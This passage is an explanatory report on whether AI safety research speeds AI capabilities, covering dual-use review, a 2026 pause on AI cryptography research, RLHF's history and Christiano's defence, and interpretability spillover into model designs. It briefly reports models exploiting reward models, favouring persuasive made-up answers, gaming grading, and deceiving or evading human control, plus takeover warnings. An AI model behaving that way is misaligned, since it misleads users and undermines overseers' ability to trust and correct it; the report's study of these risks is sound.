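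*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on what the research could lead to. The new approach covers dangerous experiments on pathogens that nobody thought to list, but it makes the rules harder to predict. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, gives the views of two American experts. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter regulation, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

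Others object that such rules cover too little. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and that most privately funded research escapes federal policy. The 2026 rules narrow this gap slightly, since an institution that takes federal life sciences money must now report its privately funded projects of this kind. A company that takes no such money is still restricted only by the separate laws on dangerous pathogens. A similar AI scheme based on grant conditions would miss most of the work at the leading companies, which fund their own research.

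### Where the two approaches differ

Someone who thinks in terms of information hazards usually decides alone or asks a few trusted colleagues. This is quick and few people see the result, but it has a statistical problem that Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. If ten researchers independently find the same dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A shared review body would make one judgement instead of ten, but more people would see the result, and one mistaken committee could hold up everyone's work.

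There has never been an agreed list of hazardous AI findings. Until 2026, biologists could check a list to see whether an experiment needed review, but AI safety researchers had to guess how others might use their results. A list of AI topics would be hard to write because an idea from interpretability could prove useful in almost any part of training. The biologists' move away from lists suggests that they also found it hard to name the dangers in advance.

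The kind of harm matters more than either of these. Dual-use reviewers ask whether someone could use the research to hurt people, whereas safety research can advance AI capabilities without anyone misusing it. Biosecurity experts may disagree about how likely an attack is, but they agree that a flu pandemic would be bad, while many AI researchers think faster AI progress would be good.

The approaches also require different evidence. In the information hazard tradition, a plausible story may be enough if the outcome is bad enough. Under the 2026 biology policy, the ban applies only if the risk is substantial, but the policy requires review at a lower threshold, when relevant experts would expect a listed effect with what Baer calls "a non-trivial likelihood". Flu researchers could point to ferrets that had caught the virus. A safety researcher could get comparable evidence by building the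 suspected improvement into a model and measuring the effect, but that would be capabilities research, and if the improvement worked, the researcher would have a more dangerous secret than before.

Neither approach gives researchers much opportunity to appeal. Fouchier's employer challenged the Dutch licence requirement in court and lost in 2013, and an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers need a licence. Baer describes audits, annual reviews and penalties of up to five years without federal life sciences funding, but no procedure for contesting the independent body's recommendation. Still, a biologist who loses knows who made the decision and under what rule. A junior AI researcher whose manager calls a result an infohazard may not be able to get a second opinion, because explaining the problem to an outsider could itself break the rule. The code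 that Navaie proposed and the AI company Conjecture's internal policy are both attempts to supply a procedure.

### Three findings under both approaches

A new method for finding software flaws could help attackers break into computers and help defenders fix the flaws, so people using either the information-hazard or the dual-use approach would see the danger. A dual-use reviewer could easily picture who might misuse the method and could run it on real programs to see how many flaws it finds. Computer security also has a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. This works less well for a method than for a single flaw, because a good method might find flaws in thousands of programs, and the finder can't privately warn everyone who wrote them.

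The US government has already influenced who can use AI models with this skill. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump administration approved, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two models offline to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. More than 100 security experts and executives protested against the directive in a letter, which Ortutay (2026) describes in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that many of them already used other models for the same work, and that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders without a good reason. Their argument is a form of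 the rediscovery objection, since attackers could use other models instead.

The second finding is an explanation of how a language model copies a name from several pages back, with a hint that engineers could build the mechanism more cheaply. A dual-use reviewer would look for someone who might misapply the finding, find nobody and approve the paper. The reviewer could count faster AI progress as a negative consequence for society, but would then have to stop ordinary papers on cheaper training first, since they speed up AI far more directly. Someone worried about information hazards would see an idea hazard. Editing the paper could not remove it, because the auditor and the engineer need the same explanation.

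A scaling law, a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more size, data and computing power, is harder to classify. It can advance capabilities without being misused, because a company that uses it as intended gets a more powerful model for the same money. A dual-use reviewer would again find little to object to. Under Bostrom's typology, the fitted numbers are a data hazard, because they help a developer divide its budget between a bigger model and more data. The general finding that more spending reliably improves performance is closer to an attention hazard, because it could attract investors. An author could publish the general finding and withhold the numbers. But a rich company can pay for experiments to fit its own, so withholding them would mostly hinder small developers and outside researchers, including those who want to forecast when AI will become dangerous.

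### Dual-use rules for AI

People have tried several times to apply dual-use rules to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended in 2018 that AI researchers take the dual-use nature of their work seriously and borrow practices from fields with more experience, such as computer security. OpenAI cited possible misuse when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages the following year. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on their training and safety tests for "dual-use foundation models". It defined these partly by their size and partly by their ability to do dangerous things, such as helping people make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. Evading control goes beyond misuse, since the model itself would be doing the harm. The order covered models but not papers, even ones that helped everyone build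 such models sooner. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The 2026 biology policy places few limits on AI. It sets up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology but does not ban its use in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Baer explains that the policy generally allows purely computational research, but it covers plans to make a dangerous organism in the laboratory even if a computer produced the design.

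Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers had borrowed too readily from computer security. In their analysis, whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends not only on whether attackers would have learned the secret anyway, but also on whether each side can understand and apply the knowledge. Defenders also need enough people working on a solution, a solution that works, and a cheap way to get it to everyone at risk. Software does well on these counts because, once a flaw is public, many people can help fix it and the maker can send the repair to millions of computers at little cost.

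Much AI misuse exploits people and institutions rather than software. If a paper shows how to imitate a person's voice, no update can make the public better at recognising fakes. A detection tool may help until a better imitation defeats it, and a bank that identifies customers by voice could take years to change its procedures. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought that publication might favour defence less in AI than in software security. They did not conclude that AI research should be secret, but wanted researchers to judge each kind of knowledge separately and to learn from other fields too. Their reasoning is, if anything, more worrying for capabilities spillover, because the only remedy for dangerous AI arriving early is finished safety research, which can't be sent out as an update.

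### The pause in code-breaking research

The closest AI has come to dual-use review is a pause at several companies in late 2026. It covered research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, not cybersecurity research in general. The fullest account is a Reuters report carried in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), in which two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms that the administration asked for a pause but found it unclear whether every company complied. Officials feared, among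 other things, that China might steal the work. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinates with it.

The companies have confirmed only part of this. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data and released the idea, which had effects of its own. After the NSA and US technology companies announced on 2 December that important cryptography was weaker than people had believed,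 the price of bitcoin fell sharply, and Google and the software organisation Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption.

The NSA is also considering rules that would outlast the pause. According to Geo News, these could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the government means to make them binding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Some foreign cryptographers could even lose access to their own work if it were classified. The joint statement makes an argument similar to Soghoian's about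 the research itself, citing cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

This case falls somewhere between a software flaw and a faked voice on Shevlane and Dafoe's test. Newer encryption standards fix the weaknesses, but organisations are slow to adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier plans. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that China's AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese developers could find the same weaknesses that quickly, secrecy would stop protecting many organisations before they had switched.

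## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a model toward outputs that people prefer. Safety researchers published it in stages from 2017, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. People who accuse safety research of speeding up AI cite RLHF more than almost any other example.

### How it works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which makes it good at continuing documents but not necessarily at helping anyone. Someone who types a question may get back more questions, because questions often come in lists. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so developers train a model on people's judgements to approximate one.

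They usually start by training the language model on good answers that people have written. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. They assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the scores:

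P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read, so a limited number of judgements can guide a great deal of training.

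In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, several organisations got this to work with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that was already fairly mature. OpenAI researchers had introduced PPO in 2017 for tasks such as playing video games and controlling simulated robots.

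Developers also penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started. If β is the weight of the penalty and *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, the ideal trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model originally gives an evasive answer 80% of the time and a helpful one 20% of the time, and the helpful answer scores two points higher. The helpful answer's share rises to about 65% with β = 1 and to about 93% with β = 0.5. A lighter penalty therefore produces more of the answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

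Some of those mistakes come from the human raters. In the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (Buck, 2022), a user called davidad pointed out that raters approve of an impressive but made-up answer more than of "I don't know". Another commenter, Sam Marks, offered a toy example in which one part of a model tries to be true and persuasive, another only true, and another only persuasive. If raters can measure only persuasiveness and the purely persuasive part is best at it, training gives that part all the influence, and the model stops trying to be true. Marks doubted that this explained much of what goes wrong in practice, and Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, replied that the example assumes a model that can't improve at both truth and persuasiveness.

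### From backflips to ChatGPT

In 2017 Christiano, then at OpenAI, worked with colleagues there and at Google's DeepMind to train simulated robots and game-playing systems from human comparisons. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback, with each comparison supplying at most one bit. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* also gives the 900-bit figure.

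Christiano wanted to use the method on language models, but an attempt that year with an older kind of model didn't look promising enough to scale up. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, training GPT-2 to summarise articles and to continue text in a given style. In a 2020 follow-up, people preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to those from a model about ten times as large that had learned only from written examples. When the researchers trained too hard against the reward model, its scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less.

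OpenAI applied the method to general requests in InstructGPT, which it published in early 2022. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, mostly for prompts from OpenAI's customers. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. Reinforcement learning for this larger InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

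A preference for the small model's answers doesn't mean that it knew more than GPT-3. The method lowered scores on some academic tests until the researchers mixed some of the original text prediction back into the training. But customers pay for useful answers, so a small model that people prefer is a commercial gain regardless of how much it knows. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note written soon afterwards, made this connection, saying that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested". However, it described the result as equal performance, which is a stronger claim than the raters' preferences support.

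OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had trained the model with RLHF on conversations, and it let anyone use it free. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, an AI safety researcher, describes RLHF as one of the main methods for refining deployed systems. He says ChatGPT and Meta's Llama use it and Anthropic uses variants.

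### Christiano's defence

Christiano published a defence of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback in January 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI. It starts from a view Christiano had held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align AI is to have people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge a model's actions by their expected consequences, and to train the model to take actions they rate highly. Christiano expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was able to overpower the people judging it. But Christiano thought it was unclear whether these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society, including alignment research. Many proposed solutions also had the same basic structure of learning from expensive human judgements.

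Christiano says that before 2017 most machine learning researchers thought training on human judgements was impractical for mundane reasons, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. RLHF showed that it was practical. Researchers could then build methods on top of it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. They could also study how RLHF failed in real systems instead of guessing. On AXRP, for example, Emmons discusses an attempt to work out mathematically how deception could arise from RLHF in systems that companies have already deployed.

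On spillover, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and developers had other makeshift ways to fix obvious faults. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it. He expected safety research in general to account for a small share of capabilities progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up AI.

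Christiano also doubted that slowing progress in this way would help much. He argued that if nobody used RLHF, people would underestimate how capable their models were until someone demonstrated it, and would then catch up suddenly. Companies that had spent less on AI could also increase their spending faster later. He thought it significantly safer for the first training runs of a world-changing AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, presumably because spending could not then jump so far so quickly. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers had nearly dangerous systems to study, so he considered time gained years earlier less valuable. The earlier example, in which the last month before the deadline is worth four ordinary ones, relies on this assumption.

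In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that this work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The footnote puts Christiano among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top ten.

The defence does not cover all RLHF work, and would exclude a project that only makes a chatbot more agreeable. Christiano rejected "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'" and thought that each project needed an argument that it addressed an important failure. Examples of suitable projects included training models to be correct when people can't easily check the answer, and finding cases in which a model has information that it doesn't give its users.

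### The $10 billion estimate

One commenter could not see how Christiano could call RLHF commercially unimportant just after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The commenter attributed most of this effect to RLHF, which they considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They had warned for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and recalled that Christiano had thought such a large effect unlikely.

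Christiano replied that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models, let the public talk to it directly, and arrived when few people had noticed how much the underlying models had improved since GPT-3. He argued that the improvement was so much larger than people realized that they would have noticed it soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He allowed that someone could reasonably call releasing ChatGPT "a really destructive decision", but did not think it had caused $10 billion of investment that would otherwise never have happened.

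Christiano and the commenter turned out to have been counting different things. The commenter meant all AI spending in 2023, including spending inside companies such as Google, and put the total at $200–500 billion. Another participant thought this was too high, calculating that four technology companies spending $50 billion each would each have to hire about 55,000 people. On the commenter's definition, $10 billion was only 2–5% of the total, and Christiano was happy to accept it. He estimated that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that without the ChatGPT release AGI would have come one to four weeks later. The commenter put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that much of the new money would go directly toward AGI and that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race.

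These guesses can be put into the earlier break-even calculation. On Christiano's figure of a few days lost, the early work did more good than harm if it gave safety researchers more than a few days' worth of the whole field's output. The commenter attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which makes the loss four to eight weeks or more. Some of RLHF's defenders would say it contributed more than even that to safety research, so agreeing on the size of the spillover would not end the argument.

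#### What would have replaced it

The size of the effect also depends on what OpenAI would have used instead of RLHF. Two of its models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests showing a real but modest improvement with text-davinci-003, though OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

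Others thought that a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries more about its worst outputs than its average quality, and that RLHF may do more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that insulted and threatened some users. The commenter with the $10 billion estimate took the chatbot as a sign of what companies would have had without RLHF, and called it "economically unviable". But this interpretation relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. One reply held that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models without RLHF repeated themselves less.

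They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano believed that John Schulman had led the team that built ChatGPT. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, and Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. The commenter answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would help companies sell AI. Christiano doubted it, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. The commenter would have been more impressed by RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano, and did not count Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

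Anthropic could have launched a chatbot first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed the first version of its model Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic was unsure how safe Claude was and did not want to start a race. This suggests that ChatGPT's release brought the chatbot boom forward by months rather than years. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of RLHF, since Amodei also co-authored the 2017 paper.

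### No research, private research or later publication

People in this dispute conflate three options that safety researchers had: leaving RLHF alone, developing it without publishing it, and publishing it later. Nearly all of the evidence above concerns the effect of leaving it alone.

If Christiano's group had not developed RLHF, someone else would probably have done so within a few years. Researchers had trained simpler systems on human preferences before 2017, and the formula for turning comparisons into scores dates from the 1950s. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control, so its parts were available to many people. However, nobody can run the test the commenter asked for, because any team that built RLHF after the 2017 paper came out might have got the idea from it.

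Leaving RLHF alone might also have slowed the scaling of language models. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one recalled that OpenAI's early language models "weren't smart enough" for RLHF, and said this was the whole reason for scaling them up. Another remembered that OpenAI's safety team had done the scaling work partly to forecast AI progress. If they are right, the attempt to use RLHF encouraged OpenAI to build bigger models, which may have sped up capabilities more than RLHF itself did. Christiano made a related concession in the comments. He said the main argument that safety-motivated people's work had done harm was that they had helped train language models, ahead of anything about RLHF.

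Developing RLHF in private is the alternative most relevant to a researcher with a finished result, and the $10 billion estimate has little bearing on it. OpenAI both did the research and built ChatGPT, so its product staff would have known the method even if the company had published nothing, unless the safety researchers had hidden it from their own colleagues. Secrecy would mainly have slowed companies trying to catch up after ChatGPT. OpenAI's two closest rivals would have known at least the basic idea, because DeepMind had co-written the first paper and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Meta and smaller developers might have needed longer, but there is no good way to estimate how much longer from the public record. University researchers would also have had less chance to study the method's faults.

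In December 2022, Buck thought that research on making RLHF itself more efficient probably helped alignment but might also boost capabilities, and so preferred that people do it privately, or at least not promote it heavily. Buck found it more promising to use RLHF as a building block in more ambitious alignment methods. A commenter questioned the distinction, arguing that if RLHF needed fewer judgements, developers could get them from experts who had time to think, which would be good for alignment. The commenter added that the more ambitious methods could also advance capabilities, for instance by stopping the offensive outputs that were probably keeping Google from releasing its models.

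Christiano's own experience lends some support to publishing later. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger, so most of the follow-up work that RLHF was meant to prepare for had to wait. Christiano considered this the best argument that the early work had achieved little, because safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to small models. That argument is about when to do the research, not when to publish it. But if few people could build on RLHF in 2019, holding a finished paper for two years would have slowed safety research less than Christiano expected at the time. For the same reason, it might not have slowed capabilities research much either.

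### AI feedback and step-by-step supervision

Safety researchers later produced other training methods that companies wanted for their performance. In late 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI system. Developers write a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trains on the revised versions. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles. These choices then train a reward model, as people's choices would. Anthropic's co-founders say early versions were quite complicated, until the team realised it could rely on language models being good at multiple-choice exams.

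The safety motive for AI feedback was to make a model's values explicit and to supervise systems that produce more than people can check. But AI feedback is also much cheaper, because it doesn't require paying human raters. In 2023, Google researchers compared summaries from models trained with each kind of feedback. People preferred both models to an ordinary fine-tuned model, choosing the one trained with AI feedback 71% of the time and the one trained with human feedback 73% of the time. Getting nearly the same result for less money would appeal even to a company that didn't care about safety.

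Developers can also swap in any principles they like. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, makes the general point in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that people can easily repurpose techniques for building safe systems to build less safe ones. He also argues that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities while leaving the world just as vulnerable to dangerous technologies. On this view, even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous because of what it will help people discover.

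Process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, has a similar history. An ordinary reward for solving a maths problem depends on the final answer, so a model can earn it with faulty reasoning. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong and trained a reward model on the marks. The reward model then chose the best of up to 1,860 solutions that a language model had written for each problem. This solved 78% of a sample of competition problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers also preferred the method for safety reasons, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. They released 800,000 of the marks and hoped that the better performance would encourage others to adopt the method.

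They treated spillover as a benefit. If safer methods also work better, developers have a commercial reason to use them, and safety researchers don't have to persuade anyone to accept a worse product. Someone worried about timelines would reply that these methods still lead to more capable systems sooner. A method can do both, and the balance depends on how much safer it makes the systems built with it.

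It is less clear how widely step-by-step supervision spread. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried it while developing R1, a model released in January 2025 that works through problems at length before answering, and reported that the attempt was unsuccessful. DeepSeek found that steps were hard to define and judge, and that models learned to exploit the reward model. Its main gains came from rewarding correct final answers. With that training, an early version went from solving about 16% of the problems in a US mathematics competition to 71%.

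### Reinforcement learning in newer models

Rewarding correct answers has since become a standard part of training. A program can check a mathematical result or run tests on code, so developers need neither a human rater nor a model of one. SDPO, the technique that Epoch AI's agents failed to reinvent, refines this kind of training. The RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* describes human preferences as what developers turn to when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

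This makes it harder to say how much RLHF contributed to today's capabilities. RLHF gave OpenAI's staff years of practice running reinforcement learning on language models, and they could reuse the software and much of the mathematics when a checker replaced the reward model. But PPO came from capabilities research, and the idea of rewarding a program for passing its tests is fairly obvious. Developers could have got from PPO to the newer training without RLHF, though perhaps not as quickly.

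*'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that Christiano warned an audience in Toronto that November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The worry is that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is consistent with the 2023 defence, which allowed that simple versions of learning from human judgements might prove "totally unworkable". In the discussion below it, Christiano also wrote that an AI trained to seek high reward might eventually hack the reward, and he wanted safety researchers to study this in weaker systems first.

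## Interpretability research

RLHF changed how models behave, so companies could use it directly in their products. Interpretability researchers mostly study models that are already trained, so their work advances capabilities only if engineers use an explanation of one model to improve the design or training of another.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who in 2021 compared this to a programmer working back from a finished program to human-readable source code. The research produces explanations, such as what makes a single neuron (one of a network's small computing units) respond or how a group of components carries out a task. It also produces tools for reading or altering a model's internal activity while it runs.

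Engineers who know what a model component does can look for a more efficient replacement, and those who know why a model fails can fix the cause. Engineers have mostly managed without such knowledge, by changing a design and seeing whether it performs better. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one participant relayed the argument that as models grow and each trial costs more, researchers who can't afford many trials may turn to interpretability for ideas.

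Understanding how models work also has commercial value. Amodei has written that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical businesses don't use AI because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour. If interpretability removed that obstacle, developers could sell to those customers and spend some of the revenue on larger models.

### From induction heads to Hyena

The standard example of spillover starts with the mechanism that lets a language model repeat a name from several pages back. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and components called attention heads let it use earlier tokens to predict the next one. If a story mentions "Mrs Okafor" and the model later reaches another "Mrs", two heads help it predict "Okafor". The first has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so the record for "Okafor" is "Mrs". The second, called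 the *induction head*, finds earlier tokens whose record matches the current token, in this case "Okafor", and makes the model more likely to predict them. This also works on random strings of letters, so a model can continue patterns that never appeared in its training data.

Anthropic's researchers described induction heads in small models in 2021. In 2022 they argued that these heads might account for most of the ability of transformers, the standard design for language models, to learn from earlier text in their input. They found that the heads form early in training, during a short period in which models also become much better at using earlier text. Removing the heads from small models weakened that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time.

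Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were clearly worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tests to investigate why. In the induction test, a special marker appears within a string of symbols and again at the end, and the model has to produce the symbol that followed the marker's first appearance. In the recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2".

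Older state space models did badly on these tests, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to pass them. One part of H3 holds the most recent tokens in a shifting memory, which lets it match a token with the one before it. Another part stores a value for the rest of the text. H3 multiplies the signals together so that the stored value gets through only when the current token matches. In effect, this rebuilds the copying mechanism from parts that need less computation.

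They then trained small language models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's prediction of the next token is about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test (guessing: 5%) | Recall test (guessing: 25%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
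|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86% | 24.9 | – |

On its own, H3 beat the older Gated State Spaces design by three points. The gap shrank to 0.2 points when each design had two attention layers, which can already copy. An engineer who had never heard of induction heads could have come within about 1% of H3's best result by combining Gated State Spaces with attention, as its designers had done. The results might differ for larger models.

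Fu and colleagues took the induction test, and the reason for caring about it, from Anthropic's work. Much of the rest was available to them without it. Researchers had tested networks on associative recall since at least 2014. The multiplications came from an older method called linear attention, and much of the speed came from a better algorithm for running state space models on graphics chips. The recall test alone would also have revealed a weakness in state space models, though a milder one.

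In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) tried to do without attention entirely. Three of them had worked on H3. Their design, Hyena, alternates between long convolutions, which blend each token with all earlier ones, and gates, which multiply the result by a signal computed from the text. H3 is a version of Hyena with two such rounds, and Gated State Spaces is a version with one.

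Interpretability contributed more here. Poli and colleagues described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". They made harder versions of the tests, with longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and used the scores to compare ways of building the convolutions. They also cited the 2022 induction heads paper as evidence that language models use only a small portion of what attention can do, which gave them reason to think that a substitute that needed less compute was possible. The idea of adding more rounds, however, came from fast algorithms for multiplying matrices.

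For a text of *L* tokens, the computation needed grows as *L*² for attention and as *L* log *L* for Hyena. By these formulas, going from 2,048 tokens to 65,536 multiplies attention's computation by 1,024 and Hyena's by about 47. In practice, Hyena ran 100 times as fast as well-optimised attention on texts of about 64,000 tokens. On shorter texts, it matched a 335-million-parameter transformer with 20% less training computation. All the language tests used models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than GPT-3.

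Neither design replaced attention. *Zoology* (2023), a later paper, traced most of the remaining disadvantage of efficient language models to recall, the skill that H3's designers had tried to provide. Later designs in the same family have done better. Mamba (2023), co-written by one of H3's designers, built on H3 and also used an induction test. AI21 Labs and Nvidia have released language models that mix Mamba layers with attention, and biologists used a descendant of Hyena in Evo, a model that analyzes and generates DNA sequences. The companies with the strongest models keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they have adopted any of this research.

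Interpretability therefore helped capabilities researchers in this case, and H3 appeared only nine months after the 2022 paper. But it mainly gave them a good test and an argument for using it, and researchers who already wanted more efficient attention had several other ways to make progress.

### Soares and the case for closing

In 2023, the H3 and Hyena papers gave people worried about spillover concrete examples. One commenter on LessWrong argued that great work, such as Anthropic's on transformer circuits, attracts many researchers to interpretability, which would be a huge benefit if they went on to do useful safety research. Another replied that such work also attracts people who want to build better architectures, citing Hyena. The second commenter agreed that the transformer circuits work was great and was glad to have read it, but expected that publishing it had been "pretty harmful".

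Nate Soares argued in a post that year for keeping some of the research private. Soares had long supported interpretability in public and still did, calling it some of the best work that many people could do in small steps. But a better understanding of how AI systems work might also help others improve them significantly. Soares therefore encouraged researchers to keep their work private once they understood something that could advance the most capable systems.

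Soares guessed that interpretability researchers were not yet close to such insights, and that closing the field then would have hindered growth that it needed. But if the field ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, Soares expected it to "start stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", so it would have to go private before then. Soares admitted that this would slow the research and offered no good solution beyond a network of people across organisations who promised not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

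Soares also thought it much more important to stop people publishing research that was openly about capabilities, and wrote that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start there. This weakens the case for withholding interpretability research while capabilities researchers go on publishing, since one withheld hint matters less when so many results are public. One commenter made a similar point, and added that any capabilities advance based on interpretability should at least be interpretable itself. Another doubted this, because people can build a system from parts they understand without understanding the whole.

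### The opinions that Hobbhahn and Chan collected

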